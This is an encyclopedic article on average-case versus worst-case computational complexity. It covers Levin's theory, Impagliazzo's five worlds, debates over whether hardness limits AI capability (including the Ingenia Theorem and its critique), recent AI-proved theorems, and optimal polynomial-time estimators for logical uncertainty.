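# Average-case and worst-case complexity in arguments about AI capability and alignment

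## Hard in the worst case, hard on average: Levin's theory

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. An algorithm's worst-case complexity is the amount it needs on the hardest input of each size, and its average-case complexity is the average amount it needs on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. The two can differ greatly. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist at Boston University, founded a general theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s. Three debates about artificial intelligence now use the distinction: how much computational hardness limits AI, what probability to give a mathematical fact that would take too much computation to establish, and whether a safe system needs a guarantee for every input.

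### Running time, P and NP

Theorists measure running time by counting an algorithm's elementary steps as a function of the input's length, n. Big-O notation drops constant factors and smaller terms, so an algorithm that takes 3n² + 50n steps runs in time O(n²). By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its worst-case time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time, such as 2^n, grows too fast to qualify. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30.

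The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check efficiently. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

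A reduction efficiently translates inputs of one problem into inputs of another that have the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The friends problem is NP-complete. So is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

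Every definition so far concerns the worst case. An NP-hard problem might still be easy on nearly all the inputs anyone meets.

### Averaging over inputs and averaging over coin tosses

Sorting shows the size of the gap, and it needs no unproved assumptions. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item of the list as a pivot, compares every other item with it, and then treats the smaller items and the larger items in the same way. Suppose the program always picks the first item and the list happens to be in order already. Each round then removes only the pivot, and a million items cost n(n − 1)/2, or about 5 × 10^11, comparisons. If all orderings of the list are equally likely, the average is roughly 2n ln n, about 2.8 × 10^7. (Smaller terms bring the exact mean nearer to 2.5 × 10^7.)

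That average rests on a doubtful assumption about the lists, since real lists often arrive nearly sorted. The usual remedy is to pick the pivot at random, which makes the expected number of comparisons about 2n ln n for every list, including sorted ones. The average is then over the algorithm's coin tosses, which the programmer controls, rather than over the inputs. Nobody knows a comparable method for an NP-hard problem, so a claim that such a problem is easy on average has to specify a distribution over its inputs.

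### Levin's criterion

Researchers had analysed particular algorithms on random inputs for decades. Donald Knuth surveyed such work on sorting in 1973, and Richard Karp's 1977 method for the travelling salesman problem in the plane became a well-known example of good typical running time on an NP-hard problem. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) recount in *Average-Case Complexity* that these successes led to the opposite question of whether some problems in NP have no algorithm that is good on average under natural distributions.

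Levin's two-page 1986 paper, *Average Case Complete Problems*, introduced a framework for studying how hard NP problems are on average. A distributional problem is a computational problem paired with a probability distribution over its inputs. The class DistNP consists of NP problems paired with distributions for which a computer can find, in polynomial time, the cumulative probability of any string x, meaning the total probability of all strings up to x in dictionary order. Trevisan (2014), in *Notes for Lecture 8 & 9*, explains the restriction informally by saying that someone had to generate the inputs, and if the solver has limited computing power, it seems fair to limit that person's too.

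Polynomial expected running time is a poor criterion for calling a distributional problem easy, because it can depend on the kind of machine used. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on most inputs and 2^n steps on a 2^−n fraction of them. The slow inputs add only 2^n × 2^−n = 1 to the expected time, which stays near n². On a kind of machine that squares every running time, they add 2^(2n) × 2^−n = 2^n, so the expected time becomes exponential. A polynomial worst-case bound remains polynomial when squared, and a useful average-case criterion should also survive this change. Median running time does, but it is too lenient, since it would count an algorithm as efficient even if it took exponential time on 30 per cent of its inputs.

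Levin's repair is to average a small power of the running time. Write t(x) for the time on input x. The algorithm is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0,

E[t(x)^ε] = O(n),

where E is the average over inputs of length n from the stated distribution. In the example, ε = 1/2 works. The ordinary inputs contribute about n, and the slow ones contribute 2^(n/2) × 2^−n = 2^(−n/2), which is next to nothing. After the squaring, ε = 1/4 gives exactly the same two numbers.

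The criterion implies that the probability of a running time of T or more is at most a constant times n/T^ε, so slower inputs must be rarer. Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), considers this trade-off the real point of the definition. Someone who samples at random to find an input that takes the solver T steps needs time that grows as a power of T. The problem-setter therefore has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

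An algorithm that is polynomial on average is always correct, though sometimes slow. Adding a time limit turns it into an errorless scheme. The user chooses a failure rate δ, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, giving the correct answer on all but at most a δ fraction of inputs, where it answers "don't know". Impagliazzo proved that the two notions are equivalent. A heuristic scheme has the same time limit but may give wrong answers on a δ fraction of inputs, without indicating which. Any errorless scheme becomes a heuristic one if it guesses instead of answering "don't know". Impagliazzo did not know whether heuristics for all of NP would yield errorless algorithms for all of NP, and thought the question worth exploring.

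### Reductions that respect probability

Ordinary reductions don't work here because they can map likely inputs to very unlikely ones. Suppose a reduction maps half of the first problem's inputs to strings with total probability 2^−n in the second problem. An algorithm for the second problem can take exponential time on all those strings and still run in polynomial time on average. Using that algorithm to solve the first problem would take exponential time on half of its inputs.

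Levin therefore added a condition called domination. For every string y, the probability that the translation outputs y on a random input of the first problem may exceed the probability of y in the second problem by at most a polynomial factor. If an algorithm for the second problem does badly only on rare inputs, the translation produces those inputs at most that factor more often. An algorithm that does well on average on the second problem therefore also gives one that does well on average on the first.

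Domination makes it much harder to find a complete problem, meaning a member of DistNP to which all the others reduce. The standard choice in the worst-case theory is bounded halting, the problem of deciding whether a given program can accept a given input within a time limit if it makes the right guesses. The textbook reduction copies the input x into the new instance. But x might have probability 1/4 under its original distribution, while a uniformly random string of the same length n equals x with probability 2^−n, so the reduction violates domination by an exponential factor.

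The solution is to compress x first. The strings can be laid end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as wide as its probability. A binary fraction of about log₂(1/p) digits can identify a stretch of width p, so a string of probability 1/4 gets a code of only a few digits, and a random bit string of that length matches the code with probability not far from 1/4. The new instance contains the code and a program that decodes it before doing the original work. Finding a string's stretch requires its cumulative probability, so this step relies on the restriction in the definition of DistNP.

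Levin proved that random tiling is complete for DistNP. A tile is a square with a letter at each corner, and two tiles may touch only where their letters match. An instance gives a set of legal tiles, a size n, and the beginning of a row, in which each tile is chosen uniformly at random from the legal tiles that fit the one before it. The question is whether the row extends to a full n-by-n square. A finished square can record every step of a computation, so any problem in NP can be encoded as a tiling problem. If random tiling has an algorithm that is polynomial on average, every problem in DistNP has one. In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin extended the completeness result from computable distributions to all samplable ones, those from which some efficient program can draw examples.

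The theory has been less useful for problems people already cared about. Bogdanov and Trevisan concede in their survey that it reveals little about whether random instances of SAT are hard under natural distributions, and they describe the known complete problems as somewhat artificial.

Some evidence suggests that DistNP contains hard problems. In *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, Goldreich cites a result from his work with Ben-David, Chor and Luby that if all of DistNP is easy on average, then nondeterministic and deterministic exponential time, 2^O(n), coincide. Nondeterministic time allows lucky guesses, as NP does. Any problem in nondeterministic exponential time can be rewritten by reading each input as a binary number N and replacing it with a row of N ones. This makes the input exponentially longer, which puts the rewritten problem in NP. The distribution can then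 give all the probability at each length to the row of ones. With only one possible input per length, the average case is also the worst case, so an algorithm that is polynomial on average solves the rewritten problem in time polynomial in N, which is 2^O(n) in the original length n. Few theorists expect the two classes to coincide, but assuming that they differ is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make them equal and nobody has shown the converse.

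### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five possible worlds, each consistent with what had been proved at the time, shows most clearly how much room this leaves. Three of the worlds are defined partly by whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on almost all random inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Encryption schemes and digital signatures in the modern sense cannot exist without one-way functions.

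| World | NP in the worst case | NP on average | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | no | no |
| Heuristica | hard | easy | no | no |
| Pessiland | hard | hard | no | no |
| Minicrypt | hard | hard | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | hard | hard | yes | yes |

Impagliazzo tells the story through a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem Gauss cannot solve. In Algorithmica Grouse has no hope of succeeding. In Heuristica hard problems exist, but Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss a day. In Pessiland Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but cannot solve them either. A one-way function f would fix this, because Grouse could choose x, announce f(x), and ask Gauss for x. In Cryptomania Grouse and a favourite pupil can even agree on the secret answer while Gauss hears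 everything they say.

Impagliazzo explains why Heuristica may be worse than Algorithmica for practical purposes, even though it looks as good. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem depends on how long the problem took to think up. Suppose solving takes twice as long as posing, and each solution suggests the next problem. A first problem that took time T to pose takes 2T to solve. The second has taken 3T to reach, so it takes 6T to solve. The third has taken 9T to reach and takes 18T to solve, and after a modest number of rounds the problems take too long to solve.

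Impagliazzo judged Cryptomania closest to the real world because nobody had broken the public-key system RSA. The evidence is still the lack of a known break. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that no AI had publicly shown it could break widely used modern encryption.

Nobody has proved that any of these worlds is impossible. If one-way functions exist, then some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, and that in turn implies P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse of either step. In particular, nobody has shown that P ≠ NP makes any NP problem hard on average, so a proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but not Heuristica.

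### Attempts to rule out Heuristica

The natural plan is a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, a procedure that solves every instance of SAT by querying a solver that is only good on average. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow found in 1993 why a simple version probably fails. In that version, the procedure writes down all its queries in advance, and each one, taken alone, looks like a random draw from a fixed distribution. A sceptic who knew what fraction of such queries have the answer "yes" could then check a claim that a formula is *un*satisfiable. The claimant would run the procedure many times and supply certificates for the "yes" answers, and the sceptic would count them. If the claimant hid more than a few "yes" answers, the count would be noticeably too low. Unsatisfiable formulas would therefore have short certificates, much as satisfiable ones do, and most theorists think that is false.

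Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the obstacle to every reduction that fixes its questions in advance and works with any solver. In a later version of *Average-Case Complexity* (2008), they write that the remaining routes are reductions whose questions depend on earlier answers and reductions that use the solver's code, not just its replies.

Shuichi Hirahara bridged a gap of this sort in 2018 with reductions for certain problems in meta-complexity, the study of computational tasks whose inputs are themselves computational objects. The barrier doesn't apply to these proofs because they rely on the solver being an efficient program. Hirahara's next result concerns the polynomial hierarchy, or PH, which extends NP by allowing a fixed number of alternations of "there is" and "for all". One problem in PH is deciding whether a circuit is the smallest one that does its job. In 2021 Hirahara proved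 that if every problem in PH is easy on average, then every problem in PH has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n/log n). This is the first significant link between the two kinds of hardness at this level in a long time, but that running time is barely below exponential, and the goal is polynomial time.

In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in October exactly what it would take to rule out a Heuristica for PH. They used two tasks about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps, where the program may consult an oracle for PH problems. The coarse task is to tell strings with a short program of this kind from strings that have none even when the time limit rises from t to a polynomial in t. This task is easy exactly when PH is easy on average. The fine task raises the limit only to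 t plus a polynomial in n, and it is easy exactly when PH is easy in the worst case. Ruling out a Heuristica for PH is therefore equivalent to showing that an efficient algorithm for the coarse task yields one for the fine task. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that this cannot be shown by any "relativizing" argument, one that would still hold if every computer had access to the same extra source of answers. Ruling out a Heuristica for NP would be harder still, because it would also rule one out for PH.

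AI systems have meanwhile solved several related problems. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications in the worst case. Earlier that month, an AI proved an average-case result, a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. According to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), it implies that on *most* inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with superpolynomially fewer looks at the input than classical computers need.

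In October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that SAT with three variables per clause takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm does only exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, writing eight days later, expected none in his lifetime "by man or machine". He also pointed out that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about, a possibility the recent theorems don't address.

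### Where the two notions meet

Some problems are as hard on average as in the worst case, and the discrete logarithm is the classic example. Let p be a prime and g a number whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders modulo p. Given h = g^x, the task is to find x. Suppose an algorithm succeeds on only 1 per cent of values of h. A second algorithm can use it to solve any h. It picks a random r and runs the first algorithm on h × g^r, which equals g^(x+r). This is a uniformly random nonzero remainder whatever h is, so the first algorithm finds x + r with probability 1 per cent. The second algorithm then subtracts r, checks the result by computing the power, and tries again with a new r if it is wrong. This takes about a hundred attempts on average. For a fixed p and g, the discrete logarithm is therefore either hard for nearly every h or easy for all of them.

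Problems with this property are called random self-reducible. The permanent is another example, over suitable finite number systems. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists worst-case-to-average-case reductions for other problems, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that random instances of one lattice problem are at least as hard as the worst instances of a related one, and cryptographers have since built encryption schemes on the idea. Ajtai's result does not rule out Heuristica, because the underlying worst-case problems are not known to be NP-complete.

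Average-case and worst-case complexity also coincide for every problem when inputs are drawn from the universal distribution. This distribution gives each string x a probability of roughly 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so strings with short descriptions are likely. For any algorithm and any length n, the slowest input can be described as "the first string of length n on which this algorithm takes longest", even if it looks random. That description is little longer than the digits of n, so the string's probability is at least one over some polynomial in n. An algorithm that takes polynomial time on average must also take polynomial time on an input this likely, and therefore in the worst case. Levin proved the first result of this type, and Ming Li and Paul Vitányi later gave another proof. No algorithm can compute the universal distribution, and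 sampling from it would require running random programs with no time limit, so it falls outside both DistNP and the wider class of samplable distributions.

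## Does computational hardness limit what AI can do?

If P ≠ NP, no program, including an AI system, can efficiently solve every instance of an NP-hard problem. Some writers infer from this that AI will never get far ahead of people. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used an argument of this kind in his blog post *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* to dismiss the idea that an AI could quickly redesign itself to become vastly more intelligent. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes the post at length and disputes nearly every step of its argument.

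### Naam's arithmetic

Naam starts from computational chemistry, where the running time of even the fastest and crudest methods grows as N². If designing minds is similar, designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could do twice the team's work. It could therefore design a mind √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, but only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

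This calculation assumes that the team can do only enough work to build a mind equal to itself, although it has just built one twice as intelligent. Naam's follow-up post avoids the problem by assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. That takes 2² = 4 units of work, so the new mind, which is twice as intelligent, can do 8 units and build one of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The next two generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4. If the work grows as e^N instead, the series levels off at about 3.15. Naam concludes that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly rules out a runaway.

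Gwern objects that this model gives every generation the same amount of computing. Going from 2 to 4 takes 16 units of work, which the AI could do with twice the hardware that its makers had. The next doubling needs four times the original hardware, and the one after that eight times. This hardware would be expensive, but complexity theory doesn't limit how much of it the AI can have. Gwern adds that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea of an intelligence explosion, never required unlimited growth. Even if the process stopped at four times the ability of the original designers, the AI would still be far more capable than they were.

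### Five premises

Gwern rebuilds the general argument as a chain with roughly these premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or belong to some similarly difficult class.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore manage only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly larger rewards.
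5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that no single AI will have much effect, and that AI as a whole won't either if the sum of many small effects is also small. Gwern agrees that the argument is valid but rejects its premises.

Gwern's longest reply is to Premise 1. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact, deterministic methods that work on every input, but an agent can often do without one of these properties. Gwern lists seven ways around hardness, roughly from the least important in practice to the most. The first is that a problem may belong to an easier class than people think, because a proof is wrong, a quantum computer is available or a conjecture fails. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, was refuted in October 2026, and the lack of practical effect fits the low ranking. Next come randomised algorithms, which may fail but which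 the user can run again. If each run misses the answer with probability 1/2, the chance that thirty independent runs all miss it is about one in a billion.

The third way is to settle for good average-case behaviour, as users of Quicksort do. Programmers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and type checking. In 2012 a planning program solved a SAT instance with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds. Researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, a travelling-salesman problem with about 10^386,500 possible tours.

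An agent can also specialise in a narrower problem. Sorting n items by comparisons takes at least about n log n steps in the worst case, but a program that knows its items are whole numbers from 0 to 100 can count how many there are of each and finish in linear time. An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. They didn't know the shortest tour, but they had proved a lower bound on its length. Approximation has worst-case limits too. Johan Håstad proved that when every clause of a formula has exactly three variables, it is NP-hard to satisfy more than seven-eighths of the clauses by any fixed margin, even if some assignment satisfies them all.

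The last two ways change the task. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can do well once someone paints lines or barcodes on the floor. People would never attempt some useful tasks, such as working out from a photograph's pixels alone where it was taken. For these tasks, it hardly matters how much an AI's advantage over people grows with the size of the problem.

### Small advantages

The same examples answer premise 2. Against premise 3, Gwern points out that big-O notation drops constant factors, and that better code, specialized chips and more machines can let one agent handle inputs several times larger than another can. How much this helps depends on how fast running time grows with input size. A million times more computing multiplies the feasible input size by 1,000 if running time grows as n², but if it grows as 2^n, the gain is only about 20, for example from n = 100 to n = 120.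 Premise 3 is therefore about right for tasks that take exponential time on the inputs at hand, and the dispute is then about premise 1. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems efficiently, because they would only need better heuristics than the ones people got from evolution.

On premise 4, Gwern compares human and cat brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, but the consequences for the planet were still enormous. Small differences can also decide a competition. A shipping company that saves 1 or 2 per cent on its routes has a major advantage if its rivals' profits are only a few per cent of revenue.

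One reply to premise 5 uses a chess calculation. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−476/400)), or 94 per cent, in each game. If we ignore draws and treat that as the chance of winning, Komodo wins at least three games out of five about 99.8 per cent of the time. But 94 to 6 is a large advantage. A player with a 55 per cent chance in each game wins only 59 per cent of five-game matches, and needs about a thousand games to have a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing ahead. Small advantages therefore compound only if an agent can act many times.

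AI systems may well become numerous, because they are easy to copy. Gwern notes that training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, while running a second copy of a Go program takes only another computer. Even AI systems no better than people at any single task could change the world if there were enough of them.

### Are the inputs that matter easy?

The average-case reply needs more support than Gwern gives it. Gwern appeals to instances that people meet in practice but doesn't specify a distribution, so Levin's theory alone doesn't support the claim. The success of SAT solvers shows that many formulas from planning and engineering have structure that programs can exploit, but formulas from a new source may not have it.

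Sometimes there is a good reason to expect easy inputs. Naam gave protein folding as an example of an exponentially hard problem, and the general problem is NP-hard in standard mathematical models. Yet DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins. Natural proteins are an unrepresentative sample, because evolution favours sequences that fold quickly and reliably.

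Cryptographers choose inputs to be hard. A cipher is useful only if almost every randomly drawn key resists attack, so its designers need average-case hardness. No known SAT solver can solve a formula that encodes factoring a 2,048-bit product of two random primes, though such a formula can be smaller than the planning instance from 2012.

Keith Adams (2026) proposes using computational hardness as a safety measure in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams wants people to build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against attackers, and expects natural hard problems to constrain AI systems even without such barriers. But the post's examples are the travelling-salesman problem, satisfiability and the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold), and their NP-completeness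 concerns only the worst case. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an encryption scheme on a knapsack problem in 1978, but Adi Shamir broke it a few years later because the instances it produced were easy.

Even a problem that is hard on average is no barrier to someone who can avoid solving it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets around strong encryption by intercepting computers during delivery, implanting hardware and stealing keys. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI. A commenter on that post expects that even a superintelligence would be unable to break some ciphers, but doubts that this would protect anyone from a machine that could take their computer apart.

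A complexity theorist objected to Gwern's essay on other grounds. Many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard, and accurately predicting chaotic systems may be one of them. Another is working out who would win from a randomly chosen Go position, and by how much, which might be beyond even a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy. The theorist agreed, however, that an AI can beat every human at Go without solving the game, since humans cannot solve it either. Random positions are also unlike those that arise in play, so their difficulty is weak evidence of how well a program can play. For chaotic systems, Gwern borrows a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Control may work for some systems, but nobody has shown that it is generally easier than prediction.

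One reader of the essay agreed that complexity is no barrier to general intelligence, but rejected another reader's claim that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about anything. The first reader seems right. Complexity is useful evidence about difficulty, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer rather than the worst-case complexity of finding an exact one. But theorists seldom have such average-case results for the distributions that matter.

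### The Ingenia Theorem

The strongest recent claim that hardness limits AI is about building it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues set out to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours, and can use any learning method, present or future.

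Situations are strings of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s comes from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score of random guessing. If humans might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, for example, guessing scores 1 per cent. The learning method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may be as small as one over a polynomial, so the method may fail most of the time, and the program it finds need only be slightly better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

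The proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Each input has a label, 0 or 1, and the solver can draw labelled samples from a distribution. The solver is promised that either some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss, and must determine which is true.

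An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would give an efficient randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. The algorithm treats the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, sets K = k, runs the method a polynomial number of times, tests each resulting program on fresh samples, and keeps the best one. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that does clearly better than chance. In the other case, no such program exists, so no run can produce one. Hirahara's result rules out an efficient algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance under standard assumptions akin to P ≠ NP, so AI-by-Learning must be intractable under those assumptions too.

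Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that any attempt to handle human-level situations will use astronomical resources, that systems built in the next few decades can be no more than "decoys", and that rigorous tests will expose them.

### Which distribution?

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but any distribution that an efficient program can sample in the proof. The appendix also assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The proof therefore does not rule out a method that works well on human behaviour but fails on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance.

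The theorem thus averages over situations but takes the worst case over distributions. It shows that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution. Guerzhoy notes that theorists have known this in broad terms since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Human behaviour, however, is far from arbitrary. For instance, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. Guerzhoy says that the mistake of assuming the worst-case result applies to human behaviour is like calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when it might have only two variables in each clause and so be easy.

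Guerzhoy also applies the proof to a task that computers can do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The proof still goes through if "human behaviour" is replaced with "ImageNet labels", so it would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. It would even show that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable. Image classifiers still make mistakes, but that doesn't rescue the proof, because the theorem would rule out learning to do even slightly better than chance.

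Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because their hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data and a very low target. Those conditions make the task easier, but requiring success on every samplable distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the theorem's task is no harder overall than the real one.

A repaired proof might use people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms. With pen and paper, someone could compute a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to undo. Learning such behaviour from inputs and outputs alone may well be intractable. Guerzhoy answers that real data might include the intermediate steps or the program's code, which could make learning easy. Removing both leaves a problem that is hard but no longer very interesting. Any repair would also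 have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn images easily because their design suits images, and some other design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that it is an open question whether learning human behaviour is tractable.

The original team seems not to have published a reply. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem and do not mention the objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. The rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem.

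In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reason to doubt that making minds is intractable in general, but it is weaker against the claim that learning from records of human behaviour is intractable, since evolution did not use such records.

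### Theorems proved by AI

Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. Myhrvold contrasted these problems with chess and Go, which AI had mastered, but those games are also computationally hard when generalized to boards of any size.

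In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo made a more careful case in 2025 that significant open questions would remain hard to settle, with or without AI. Finding a proof means settling whether a statement follows from some axioms, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every statement. Even where an algorithm exists, it may be useless in practice. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that some short statements about only whole numbers and addition have no proof or refutation of feasible length.

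That conclusion goes beyond the theorems. Rabin made a similar inference in 1974, when he suggested that short sentences would "very often, perhaps even almost always" have impractically long proofs. Fischer and Rabin's theorem guarantees that infinitely many sentences have such proofs, but not that typical sentences do, let alone the typical questions mathematicians ask.

Dean and Naibo accepted that their argument might come to look obsolete if automated methods succeeded often enough on the cases people care about. They observed that such methods had until then mostly settled minor questions by brute force, and that these questions were about whether a number with some easily checked property exists. A program can confirm that such a number exists by trying one number after another.

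In November 2026, AI systems produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been one of the central open questions of complexity theory. The statement covers every polynomial, so no search through examples could confirm it. The expectation that AI would be confined to minor questions of a simple form was therefore wrong.

AI's new results in mathematics do not affect the theorems of Church, Turing, Fischer and Rabin, which imply that there are statements that no AI can settle and others whose shortest proofs are too long for any computer to write down. The new results also do not show that mathematics is easy on average. Mathematicians tend to work on questions that they hope have a proof someone could read, so famous open problems are not a random sample of mathematical statements. Calculating AI's success rate would also require a list of the problems it tried, not only the ones it solved.

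## Probabilities for facts too costly to compute: optimal polynomial-time estimators

Someone who cannot work out a mathematical fact may still have to bet on it. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of two friends who see a car with the licence plate 7614829. One claims that the number is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. Neither can factor it mentally. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near N is prime, which makes the chance about 0.06 here. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, because half of all numbers are even. It is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The estimate is therefore

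0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22 per cent,

or about 24 per cent without the rounding. At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1/11, or 9 per cent. The second friend accepts and loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

With more time, the friend could have tried more primes. The estimate would have climbed to a little over 60 per cent after 269, then dropped to zero at 271. All of these changes come from computation, since the friend learns nothing new about the car.

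This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but takes too much computation to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a hidden coin landed. Thinking harder can reveal a distant digit of π but not the result of the coin toss. Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and every true statement of arithmetic about a particular number follows from the basic rules. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that 7614829 is composite as that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

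Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, posted the 2016 paper as sole author. Alexander Appel became a co-author in a 2019 revision, and the journal version, *Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators*, appeared in 2020.

### The best score an efficient algorithm can get

The theory uses Levin's distributional problems. For a random input x of size k, let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is an algorithm that outputs a number for each x in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other efficient algorithm Q,

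E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over inputs of size k and ε is negligible. Other versions of the definition allow larger margins.

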